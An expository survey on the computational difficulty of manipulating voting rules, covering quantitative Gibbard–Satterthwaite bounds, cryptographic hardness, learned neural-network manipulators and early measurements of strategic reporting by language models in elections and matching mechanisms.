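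The theorem also shows that, in at least that share of profiles, some voter can gain by reordering just four neighbouring candidates and leaving the rest of the ballot unchanged. With 20 candidates, there are 17 blocks of four neighbours and 24 ways to order each, so a voter has at most 408 ballots to test, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. This matters for hardness because a computer can find such a ballot almost at once whenever one exists, provided that the winner is quick to compute.

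The proof represents profiles geometrically, as points, and joins two points if the profiles differ in one voter's ballot. The voting rule divides the points into q regions, one for each winner, and every successful manipulation crosses a boundary between regions. But many crossings are not manipulations. If a voter moves b above a and the winner changes from a to b, the voter gains nothing by lying, whichever of the two ballots is truthful. The proof therefore depends on finding places where at least three regions meet.

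1. The boundaries are large. A rule that is far from depending on one voter must respond to at least two. Some voter can therefore switch the winner between a and b in many profiles, and a different voter can switch it between c and d in many profiles. For ten voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, a random change to the relevant voter's ballot produces each switch with probability at least 1 in 4,800.
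2. The boundaries lead to a meeting point. Take two neighbouring profiles on the a–b boundary and two on the c–d boundary, and walk from the first pair to the second by changing one voter's ballot at a time. During the first half of the walk, no voter's order of a and b changes, and during the second half no voter's order of c and d changes. The winners are a and b at the start and c and d at the end, so they have to change somewhere. If the winner switches between a and b although the voter's order of them stays the same, that voter has a profitable lie in one direction or the other. The same goes for c and d. Otherwise, a third winner appears among profiles that differ in only two voters' ballots.
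3. Hold everyone else's ballots fixed. This leaves a two-voter rule with at least three possible winners and no dictator, so the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem supplies a manipulable profile.
4. Only a limited number of walks can lead to the same manipulable profile. Because there are so many walks, there must be many manipulable profiles.

In the formula, the ε² and two of the factors of 1/n come from multiplying the sizes of the two boundaries, and the third factor of 1/n comes from the limit on the number of walks.

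Isaksson and colleagues suspect that their bound is far from the best possible. Any such bound must shrink as the number of voters grows, because under plurality a single voter can change the result only in a near-tie, and near-ties become rarer in larger electorates. They do not know whether the share of manipulable profiles must also fall as candidates are added, and they suggest that for neutral rules it might even rise.

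### Rules that are not neutral

Neutrality, which means treating all candidates alike, can conflict with treating all voters alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, cite the result that a rule that always returns one winner can do both only if the number of candidates is not a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding the divisor 1. With ten voters and four candidates, this condition fails because 2 divides 10 and 2 + 2 = 4. The theorem for neutral rules therefore covers no rule that treats all voters alike in an election of that size.

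Some elections fail to be neutral for more ordinary reasons. Mossel and Rácz mention local elections in Philadelphia in which a candidate who was not a lawyer stayed on the ballot for a judgeship that only a lawyer could hold. A search engine that combines several rankings of web pages may have to exclude pages in the wrong language.

Their theorem covers any rule for k ≥ 3 candidates that is at least ε away from every rule that nobody can manipulate. The share of manipulable profiles is then at least

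ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

This distance is more natural than the one in the theorem for neutral rules. That theorem excludes dictatorships and all other rules that depend on one ballot. It therefore excludes a rule that always elects voter 1's last choice, even though voter 1 can always gain by lying. Mossel and Rácz exclude only rules that are immune to manipulation. These are the rules that elect one voter's favourite from a fixed list, and the rules with two possible winners under which extra support never hurts a candidate.

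Without neutrality, the two large boundaries may share a candidate, so that voter 1 can often switch the winner from a to b and voter 2 can often switch it from a to c. Mossel and Rácz have to show that both switches are often possible in the same profile. They group the profiles by the full list of voters' preferences between a and b. In the main case, this list nearly determines whether voter 1 can make the switch, and the list of preferences between a and c nearly determines whether voter 2 can.

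The two lists are correlated, because a voter who ranks a highly tends to prefer it to both rivals, but the correlation is only 1/3. A result called reverse hypercontractivity then implies that two sets of profiles, each with probability δ, overlap with probability at least δ³. Two sets of probability 1/10 therefore share at least 1/1,000 of all profiles. In the overlap, two voters can produce any of three winners by changing their ballots, so the original theorem again shows that a manipulation exists. Much of the paper covers the remaining cases, including a separate version of the theorem for elections with a single voter.

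### The size of the bounds

Both papers also prove simpler versions of their bounds that contain factorials. These are stronger when there are few candidates, but they shrink much faster as candidates are added. For neutral rules, the factorial version is stronger for up to 19 candidates. The next table evaluates all four bounds for ten voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1.

| Theorem | Lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles | Value |
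|---|---|---|
| Isaksson and colleagues, factorial | ε² / (2n³q⁶(q!)²) | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Isaksson and colleagues, polynomial | ε² / (10⁴n³q³⁰) | 9 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Mossel and Rácz, factorial | ε⁵ / (4n⁷k¹²(k!)⁴) | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Mossel and Rácz, polynomial | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) | 10⁻²²¹ |

An election of this size has 24¹⁰ profiles, or about 63 trillion. The first bound therefore guarantees at least 135 manipulable profiles. The other three guarantee less than one, which is weaker than the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Choosing a different ε does not help much. Even at ε = 1, the largest conceivable distance, the polynomial bound for neutral rules is only about 10⁻²⁵.

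The bounds can be far below the true share. In the plurality election with three voters, the factorial version of Mossel and Rácz's bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the true share is one sixth. They write that they did not try to optimise their numbers and do not think their methods could produce tight bounds.

Less general theorems guarantee higher success rates. Friedgut and colleagues describe one by Dobzinski and Procaccia for two-voter elections under rules that never elect a candidate whom both voters rank below the same rival. In such elections with m candidates, a random manipulation succeeds with probability at least ε/m⁸, which is about 1.5 in a million for four candidates and ε = 0.1.

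Xia's result on small coalitions gives the true rate of decline for the common rules. Under impartial culture, the chance that some single voter can manipulate is of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. With 10,000 voters, 1/√n is 1 in 100, whereas the factor n⁻⁶⁷ in the general theorem is 10⁻²⁶⁸.

The general theorems are therefore important for the form of their bounds rather than the values. Complexity theorists call a probability negligible if it eventually falls below one over every polynomial. The theorems show that, under impartial culture, the share of profiles with an easily found manipulation is not negligible for any rule that stays a fixed distance from the immune ones. The bounds provide almost no information about a committee of ten.

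### Measured success rates

In small elections, random ballots succeed far more often than the bounds guarantee. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing language models on elections with five voters and three to five candidates, drawn under impartial culture. One voter knows the other four ballots, and a program checks every ballot that this voter could cast. The benchmark contains 300 profiles in which the voter can gain by lying and 300 in which the voter cannot. The paper reports no language-model results, but it does report what happens when the voter picks a valid ballot at random.

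| Rule | Random ballots that improve the outcome, manipulable profiles only |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff (STV with one seat) | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval (voters mark any number of candidates) | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |
| All five rules | 22.0% |

STV has the highest success rate, although it is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate, and Borda has the lowest, although the greedy algorithm manipulates it almost instantly. This order is almost the reverse of what the hardness theorems might suggest. A likely reason is that much of an STV ballot is never used, so many different rankings have the same effect, whereas every position on a Borda ballot changes a candidate's score.

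These percentages are high largely because there are few candidates. Under plurality, only the first place counts, so if there is one right candidate to put first, a random ranking of m candidates succeeds with probability 1/m. For three, four and five candidates, this probability averages 26.1 percent, which matches the rate at which random plurality ballots achieved the best possible outcome in the benchmark. With 20 candidates, the probability would be 5 percent.

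Casting a random ballot without testing it is also a poor strategy. On average, it moved the winner up the voter's true ranking by only 0.05 places, compared with 1.26 for the best ballots. The successes alone would have raised the average by at least 0.22 places, since each moves the winner up at least one place, but other random ballots elected someone worse than the honest ballot would have. However, a voter who knows the other ballots can test a random ballot before casting it, and five candidates allow only 120 rankings.

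The benchmark also does not show how often a voter has a chance to manipulate, because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues chose half of the profiles to be manipulable. In the three-voter plurality election, a given voter can gain from a false ballot in only 2 of 27 profiles. A random ballot works one time in three in those profiles, so the overall success rate is 2 in 81. The theorems give lower bounds on this overall rate, whereas the benchmark measures only the success rate in manipulable profiles.

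Measurements with many candidates are rarer. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) used 1,000 uniformly random elections at each setting to test whether one voter could elect a randomly chosen candidate. The chance fell as the number of candidates rose, up to 128. This does not answer the question that Isaksson and colleagues left open, because a randomly chosen candidate is more likely to have no chance of winning when there are many candidates, and the voter might still have been able to elect somebody else.

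Figures from small elections are also a poor guide to other settings. *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (2022) makes this criticism of the whole literature on manipulability indices, which usually come from simulations with a particular number of voters, number of candidates and distribution of votes.

### Replies on behalf of hardness

The most common objection to the theorems is that they assume impartial culture. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) criticises this reliance on stylised distributions, along with the assumption that the manipulator knows every other ballot. Friedgut and colleagues accept that real votes may be far from uniform. They add that no such theorem could hold for every distribution, because for any rule, some distributions put all the probability on profiles that nobody can manipulate.

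The choice of distribution matters even among distributions that treat the candidates alike. Aleskerov, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) compared impartial culture with impartial anonymous culture, under which every possible tally of the rankings is equally likely. With three candidates and ten voters, the probability that all voters rank the candidates identically is about 1 in 10 million under impartial culture and 1 in 500 under impartial anonymous culture. Lopsided elections are therefore more common under the anonymous version, and a single voter can seldom change their outcomes. For three candidates and up to 10,000 voters, they found that manipulable profiles were less common under the anonymous version.

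The bounds can fail when voters favor one candidate. Suppose 10,000 people vote by plurality among three candidates, and each voter independently puts x first with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4. On average x leads by 2,500 votes, and the chance that a single voter can change the result is below 10⁻¹³⁵.

The objection that impartial culture is unrealistic is a good one against the claim that real elections are often manipulable. It does little for the 1989 proposal, because a voter cannot change the result of a landslide, so computational hardness adds no protection there. The proposal would need a distribution in which manipulable profiles are common and successful ballots are hard to find, and the objection does not supply one.

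A better reply is that the theorems give a minimum for the share of all profiles in which a simple search succeeds, not for the share of manipulable profiles. Suppose half of all profiles are manipulable, and fast searches succeed in only one profile in a billion. For many combinations of n, q and ε, this is consistent with every bound in the table, and hardness would then protect nearly all of the elections that need protection. Mossel describes the theorems as showing that "manipulation is easy on average", which is too strong if it means that a fast search usually succeeds. An algorithm that succeeds once in 10²⁷ elections is compatible with average-case hardness, because it fails on nearly all of them.

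Friedgut and colleagues raise the related possibility that a few voters can find a manipulation efficiently while most cannot. The theorems do not rule this out, because they count a profile as manipulable if any one voter can gain. This would somewhat reassure an organiser worried about one particular voter, but it would be less reassuring to one worried about a party that can pick whichever supporter is in the right position. A party can also coordinate many ballots, and coalitions much larger than the square root of the number of voters nearly always succeed.

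So the quantitative theorems do not rule out a voting rule that is hard to manipulate in most of the cases that matter. Evidence from algorithms and experiments makes it doubtful that such a rule exists, but that evidence covers the familiar rules, not every possible one.

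## Cryptographic hardness and why voting rules lack it

Anyone trying to design a voting rule that is hard to manipulate in most elections could look to cryptography, which already relies on hard computations. Procaccia and Rosenschein wrote in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* that only average-case hardness could be a "truly dependable obstacle" to manipulation. Cryptographers demand more than average-case hardness, because a problem can be hard on average even if attackers solve half of all instances, and nobody would use a cipher that let an eavesdropper read half of all messages.

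A dependable computational barrier has to meet roughly these conditions:

- Instances drawn at random are hard. The defender's computer picks a key at random, so a few weak keys do no harm if it almost never picks one.
- Every attacker with feasible resources has a negligible chance of success, including attackers whose methods the designer never thought of.
- The defender can raise the difficulty. Adding 10 bits to a well-designed cipher's key barely slows the user but multiplies the work of trying every key by 1,024.
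- There is usually a secret, such as the key itself, that makes the calculation easy for the intended user and leaves everyone else with the hard version.

Elections fit these conditions poorly. Voters supply the ballots, so the organisers cannot draw them from a distribution known to be hard. In the 1989 theorem the difficulty grows with the number of candidates, and few organisers would add hundreds of candidates to deter manipulation. Elections also have no secret key, because a manipulator who has seen the other ballots knows as much about the election as the officials do.

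Raising the difficulty can have serious drawbacks even in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK that researchers found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. CyberScoop reported that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. Doubling the key size would restore the security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

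### One-way functions

Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A function f is one-way if it has both of these properties:

1. A polynomial-time algorithm computes f(x) from x.
2. If x is drawn uniformly at random, every polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x), including algorithms that make random choices, has only a negligible probability of finding an input x′ with f(x′) = f(x).

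Multiplication is the usual candidate for a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, then P and NP differ, because checking a proposed x′ is quick, and P = NP would make finding one quick as well. As far as anyone knows, P and NP could differ even if one-way functions did not exist.

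A simple function shows why NP-hardness is not enough. Its input is a logical formula made of three-item clauses, plus a true or false value for each variable. It returns the formula and one extra bit, which is 1 if the values make the formula true and 0 otherwise. Reversing an output that ends in 1 means finding values that satisfy the formula, so reversing the function is NP-hard.

If the input is drawn at random, the choice makes each clause true with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all of 100 independently drawn clauses with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. Nearly every output therefore ends in 0. An attacker can reverse any of these outputs with a choice that makes the first clause false, since that makes the whole formula false.

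Even a problem that is hard on random instances might not yield a one-way function. With a one-way function f, the defender can create a puzzle and its solution together by picking x and publishing f(x). But someone who draws a hard formula at random may be no better than the attacker at finding a solution.

Cryptographers can also repair a function f that is only partly hard to reverse. Suppose every fast attacker fails at least one time in ten. The defender can publish the values of f at 200 independent random inputs and require the attacker to reverse them all. An attacker who works on each one separately succeeds with probability at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. A classic theorem shows that, with enough inputs, attackers who use cleverer methods also fail. An election organiser cannot do the same, because the manipulator has only one problem to solve in each election.

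### A voting rule with a one-way function inside

In *Small Coalitions Cannot Manipulate Voting*, Elkind and Lipmaa (2005) nevertheless added one-way functions to Conitzer and Sandholm's pre-round of head-to-head contests, to keep voting officials from unduly influencing the result. They also showed that the hardness results hold even when a large fraction of voters manipulate, whereas Conitzer and Sandholm had considered just one manipulator.

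The results assume that the manipulators have limited computing power, and the construction is useful only if one-way functions exist. It does not make an election as hard to manipulate as a cipher is to break. Elkind and Lipmaa showed that the approach cannot achieve certain "very desirable hardness criteria". A year later, in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, Conitzer and Sandholm wrote that every attempt to make manipulation hard in most cases, such as 99 percent of them, had failed.

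A simplified design shows one reason why a one-way function may not help much. Suppose the organisers feed the complete list of ballots into such a function and read the pairings off the result. No official can then choose the pairings, and a voter may be unable to find a ballot that produces one particular set out of the roughly 650 million possible with 20 candidates. But the manipulator only needs a set that lets the favoured candidate p win, and one who knows the other votes can test as many ballots as computing time allows. If p wins with 5 percent of the possible sets and each new ballot in effect reshuffles the pairings, testing 60 ballots will turn up a winning one with a probability of about 95 percent.

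It would also make the rule behave strangely, because a voter who swapped two hopeless candidates at the bottom of the ballot could change every pairing and, through them, the winner. Any pre-round already has a similar drawback. In their work on hybrid rules, Elkind and Lipmaa note that a pre-round preserves the victory of a candidate who beats every rival head to head, if the original rule guarantees that victory, but that removing half the candidates by a different criterion is otherwise likely to change the outcome considerably.

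Conitzer and Sandholm give a more extreme example, a rule that counts a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem. Such a rule is always hard to manipulate, but honest voters would have to solve the problem too. They use the example to defend their assumption that ranking a candidate higher should generally help that candidate. Without that assumption, they argue, voters are just submitting "a string of bits without any inherent meaning". The winner of an election should depend on the ballots in a way that voters can recognise, whereas the output of a good cipher should look unrelated to the message.

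The theorems on random ballots also apply to voting rules that contain a one-way function, so a simple search still has a more than negligible chance of finding a successful manipulation when ballots are random. This is compatible with Elkind and Lipmaa's results, because a rule can be hard to manipulate in some elections and easy to manipulate in others.

The theorems do not cover rules that draw lots after the vote, or ballots that contain more than a ranking, such as the solution to a factoring problem. They also do not rule out a weaker barrier, since manipulation can succeed too often to meet cryptographic standards but too rarely to worry election organizers.

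### Hard computation and hidden information

A password protects an account mainly by being unknown. A well-designed website stores f(password) for some one-way function f, so a thief who steals the file still has to recover the password. If the password is a four-digit PIN, the thief can compute f for all 10,000 possibilities and compare the results with the stored value. If it consists of 12 random letters and digits, there are about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and trying them all would take about 100,000 years at a billion guesses a second. But if the owner leaves the password on a note beside the screen, the thief can type it in, however hard f is to reverse.

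Concealed tests also stop working if the answers leak. Factoring a 600-digit number may be very hard, but copying the factors from a leaked answer sheet is easy. Developers who evaluate AI systems withhold test questions because a system that has memorised the answers can score well without being able to do the work. Cryptographers plan for leaks by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the method except the key, which the user can replace in a moment, much faster than developers can replace a leaked test set.

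Secret ballots also hinder manipulation by hiding information, though a good opinion poll may reveal enough. The 1989 proposal does not rely on secrecy, so if finding a useful false ballot really were infeasible, the rule would be safe even if all the other votes leaked. However, a manipulator who knows those votes can test false ballots in private. A website can lock an account after five wrong passwords, but nobody can limit how many times a voter simulates the count before voting.

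### Hardness assumptions that changed in 2026

Since nobody can prove that one-way functions exist, cryptographers trust that a problem is hard when capable people have attacked it for years and failed. In 2026 AI systems became some of the strongest attackers, and several long-held beliefs about hardness changed within a few months.

One of these was the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability for formulas with three items per clause, the problem used in the 1989 proof. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm's running time must grow exponentially with the number of variables n. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and a day later Anthropic published *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a refutation by an internal Claude model with a computer-checked proof. The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than n, but the running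 time is still far from polynomial, so the refutation does not show that P equals NP or change what NP-hardness means.

OpenAI's algorithm gives a manipulator no practical help either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

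The second change affected a family of problems that cryptographers had chosen for their difficulty. Large quantum computers could break much of today's cryptography, and many of the proposed replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical lattice problem is to solve a large system of linear equations containing small random errors. In structured lattices, the numbers in the equations follow an algebraic pattern, which makes the cryptography more efficient but gives an attacker something to exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use structured lattices.

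On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of lattice results, also found by an internal Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. If n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed, the running time is n raised to a multiple of log n. Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰ as n increases from 256 to 1,024, while an exponential running time of 2ⁿ would grow from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

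The constants matter a great deal here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts who reviewed the work before publication, found that the attack does not break either standard. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are already far beyond practical reach. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) cites an estimate by the internet company Cloudflare that the new algorithms need at least billions of error-corrected quantum bits, whereas today's machines have only thousands of quantum bits of any kind. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

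The attack does mean that if designers scaled up the standards by increasing n, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than they had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break.

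The same work made other systems look safer. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured kind. Other results in the papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards all this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. In case of further surprises, it recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another. A country whose voting rule is written into its constitution can't quickly replace the rule if someone publishes a fast way to manipulate it.

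On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic systems that protect the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. But they lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so users had been relying on a weaker barrier than they thought. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Until organisations replace the affected systems, security depends partly on few people knowing the attacks, and a leak or a discovery by another team would end that secrecy.

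## What neural networks learn about manipulating votes

The hardness theorems assume a manipulator who knows every other ballot. A real manipulator usually has a poll at best, and may not be good at working out how to use it. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2025) measures how hard this more realistic task is by training neural networks to do it. A voting rule is hard to manipulate in practice if only large networks learn to profit from misreporting preferences under it, or if even the best networks capture little of the possible gain.

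### The experiment

Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 networks on elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks came in 26 sizes, and all were multi-layer perceptrons, a simple and general kind of network. Each network chose one voter's ballot, while everyone else voted honestly.

The study covered eight voting methods. Four are plurality, Borda, instant runoff (STV with one seat) and Minimax (another name for maximin). The others also build on Borda scores or head-to-head contests:

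- Black's method elects the candidate who beats every rival head to head, or the Borda winner if there is no such candidate.
- Nanson's method repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score.
- Split Cycle looks for cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. It discards the narrowest victory in each cycle, and any candidate left undefeated wins.
- Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

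A network received its voter's utility for each candidate (a number for how much the voter likes that candidate) and one of six kinds of information about the election. Suppose that, of 11 voters, four rank a b c, three rank b c a, three rank c a b and one ranks a c b. The network would then receive one of the following:

| Information | Content in this election |
|---|---|
| Plurality scores | a 5, b 3, c 3 |
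| Plurality ranking | a first, b and c tied |
| Majority matrix | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a |
| Qualitative margin matrix | the same, plus the order of the victories by size |
| Margin matrix | a beats b by 5 votes, b beats c by 3, c beats a by 1 |
| Honest winners | a, if the rule is Split Cycle |

Missing information can make a false ballot risky. In the election above, suppose one voter prefers b to c and c to a, and knows only the majority matrix. Split Cycle discards c's one-vote victory over a, so a wins. If the voter swaps b and c, b's lead over c shrinks from three votes to one. Split Cycle then discards both one-vote victories, and a and c tie. The study assumes that a fair lottery breaks ties, so the voter has an even chance of getting c instead of a.

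But the same majority matrix also fits an election in which a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 5. Honest voting in that election elects b, the voter's favourite, and the same swap produces a tie between b and c. A voter who cannot tell these elections apart has to choose the ballot that does better on average.

Holliday and colleagues scored each ballot by its profitability:

(expected utility of the submitted ballot − expected utility of the honest ballot) / (utility of the favourite − utility of the last choice).

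If the voter values b at 0.9, c at 0.6 and a at 0.1, the swap raises expected utility from 0.1 to 0.35 in the first election, for a profitability of about 0.31. In the second, it lowers expected utility from 0.9 to 0.75, for a profitability of about −0.19. Honest voting always scores zero. The researchers averaged each network's profitability over thousands of new elections and compared it with that of an ideal manipulator, who sees every ballot and always casts the most profitable vote.

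Voters' preferences came from three models. One draws each utility independently, so the rankings follow impartial culture. The Mallows model scatters voters' rankings around a shared one. The spatial model places voters and candidates at random points on a plane, and voters prefer closer candidates.

### Which rules resisted

Borda and plurality were both highly manipulable, and fairly small networks learned to exploit Borda. Black's method seems to share some of Borda's weakness because it uses Borda whenever no candidate beats all the others one-on-one.

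Under the independent and Mallows models, large enough networks given only the majority matrix learned to profit against all eight methods, though the profits varied greatly. Knowing the exact margins helped little, except against Borda and Black's method. Plurality scores were much less useful. With six candidates, networks given these scores profited against plurality and perhaps slightly against Borda, but not against the other six methods.

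Instant runoff resisted manipulation well under most kinds of partial information, although the ideal manipulator gained more from it than from some other methods. However, networks given the winner under honest voting achieved 30 to 40 percent of the ideal manipulator's gain. With the same information, networks lost on average or gained almost nothing against Minimax and Split Cycle, the two most resistant methods overall.

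Profits depended heavily on the preference model. They were highest with independent preferences, lower under the Mallows model and lowest under the spatial model, where even the best networks failed to profit against Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because only an even number of voters can produce a tied head-to-head contest.

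As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator's profit grew, but the networks captured a smaller share of it.

### Learnability compared with NP-hardness

These results do not follow the complexity classes. The next table compares them for five of the rules.

| Rule | One manipulator who knows all ballots | Networks with partial information |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | easy | high profits, even for small networks |
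| Plurality | easy | high profits |
| Minimax | easy | low profits, none in the spatial model |
| Instant runoff | NP-hard | low profits, unless the network knows the honest winner |
| Nanson | NP-hard | profits in two preference models, none in the spatial model |

The networks had less success manipulating minimax than Nanson's rule, although only Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate. A fully informed voter could try all 720 ballots in a six-candidate election, so any protection there must come from the manipulator's lack of information or skill.

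The experiment does not fully separate those two causes. A voter with a poll could simulate many elections that match it and choose the ballot that does best on average. Holliday and colleagues note that this is practical for a plurality ranking but may not be for a margin matrix, because so few simulated elections would match. Other methods might extract more from the same poll, so the networks' gains are a lower bound on what a manipulator could gain from the information.

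The training method may also have hurt the networks' performance. For each training election, a program with full information marked the best ballots, and the network learned to put as much probability as possible on them. This penalises a harmless mistake as much as a disastrous one. A ballot that is best in six elections out of ten and terrible in the other four would score better in training than an honest ballot that is best in five and nearly best in the rest. That might help explain why some networks did worse than honest voting.

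The results are also limited to elections with few candidates, a single manipulator and otherwise honest voters. The networks were small by modern standards. Each network has a separate output for every possible ranking, so Holliday and colleagues considered the method infeasible beyond six candidates.

Researchers also use "learnability" to mean how well a network can predict who wins under a rule, and this does not follow the complexity classes either. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) describes earlier networks that, in elections with 20 candidates, predicted Borda winners with up to 99 percent accuracy and Dodgson winners with up to 89 percent, although Dodgson winners can be very hard to compute. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) tested a different kind of network, also on 20 candidates. It predicted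 every Borda winner but only 49 percent of STV winners, which are quick to compute. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues trained theirs on smaller elections. Still, a network that cannot predict how a ballot will affect an STV result is unlikely to find a false ballot that helps the voter.

### How much a cautious voter needs to know

The networks could take risks as long as they gained on average. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) studies voters who refuse any risk. Such a voter casts a false ballot only if it might help and cannot hurt, whatever the unknown ballots contain. The paper measures a rule's resistance by the smallest number of other ballots a voter must know before a safe manipulation is possible.

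For scoring rules with n voters and m candidates, this number is between roughly n/m and n/2. With 100 voters and five candidates, it is 51 under plurality. If a voter knows only half the ballots, the rest could still leave their favourite tied with a rival, and voting for anyone else would then make the rival win.

Under the veto rule, a voter needs to know only about 20 other ballots to manipulate safely. Suppose a voter's last choice is e and second-to-last choice is d, and the voter knows that 21 others rank e last. For e to win or tie, each of the other four candidates would have to be ranked last on at least 21 ballots. That takes 84 ballots, and only 79 remain. Since e cannot win, the voter can safely rank d last instead.

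These numbers are for the case most favourable to the manipulator, in which the known ballots happen to be the ones the manipulator needs. They also apply only to voters who avoid all risk. A voter who accepts some losses for a gain on average can manipulate with much less information, as the networks did with a majority matrix.

Hartman and colleagues mention that a voting system could make manipulation riskier by electing a randomly drawn voter's first choice with some small probability and using the normal rule otherwise. Under plurality, this makes every false vote risky, because the voter who casts it might be the one drawn. It adds less risk under Borda, where a manipulator can leave the favourite in first place and misreport only the rest. The researchers doubt that voters would accept such a lottery in an important election.

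### Reinforcement learning and strategic opponents

In reinforcement learning, the network learns from the results of its own votes, so it does not need a program that can already find the best ballots. *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty* (Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki, 2026) uses this method to train every voter at once, in elections with up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. The voters elect a committee by approving any number of candidates.

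When the learners knew everyone's preferences and could gain by lying, they consistently learned to misreport, often by withholding approval from their favourite. When they knew only their own preferences and the distribution of other people's, they settled on approving their top few candidates. Bürgermeister and colleagues count this as truthful, because nobody approves a candidate while rejecting one they like better. They estimate that no voter could have gained more than 0.05 by switching strategy, on a scale where the voter's utilities for all the candidates add up to 1, so any gain the learners missed would have been small.

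Li and colleagues trained the voting rule as well. One network took scores from the voters and assigned each candidate a probability of winning, while another chose false scores for about a fifth of the electorate. The strategic voters each tried to maximise their own utility and did not act as a coalition. They gained from misreporting even when they knew only their own preferences, and their lies reduced overall welfare.

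Training the two networks against each other made the rule more robust. The researchers then froze the improved rule and trained new strategic voters against it. Voters who knew only their own preferences did no better than the ones the rule had trained against, but voters who knew who would win under honest voting could still exploit the rule to some extent. The same information helped most against instant runoff in the experiments by Holliday and colleagues. It can remove the risk of lying, since a voter whose last choice is about to win has nothing to lose.

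### Language models

Measurements of strategic voting by language models are still missing. When Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published their benchmark in 2026, they had found no peer-reviewed study of how often these models find a profitable false ballot when given all the other ballots. Their design would compare four prompts, which ask the model to vote honestly, remind it that honesty matters, invite it to vote strategically, or cast it as an expert in voting theory. It would also count false ballots that gain nothing, because a model may try to manipulate the vote and fail.

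The closest evidence comes from matching, in which applicants rank employers or schools and a central procedure assigns the places. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play five applicants who knew everyone's preferences. They counted a submitted ranking as truthful only if all of it matched the applicant's true preferences.

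Under deferred acceptance, each employer holds its best applicant so far but can still switch to a better one, so an applicant never gains by lying. In the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison with human subjects, the models' reports were truthful 95 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for people. Under a more complicated version, which produces better matches for applicants but sometimes rewards lying, the figures were 87 percent for the models and about 70 percent for people.

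The models lied much more under the Boston mechanism, which makes each acceptance final immediately, so an applicant rejected by their first choice may find their second already full. Their lies often won them a better place. Under the complicated version of deferred acceptance, lying often left them worse off, even in markets where a well-chosen lie would have helped. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the rules or had reasoned too elaborately. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning set to "none", so these results may understate what it could do.

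The models may have recalled some of their strategy from training text rather than calculating it. Their reasoning sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. A model trained on text about a voting rule's weaknesses might also recall a manipulation that it could not have worked out.

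## Whether failing to find a reward exploit is the same bet

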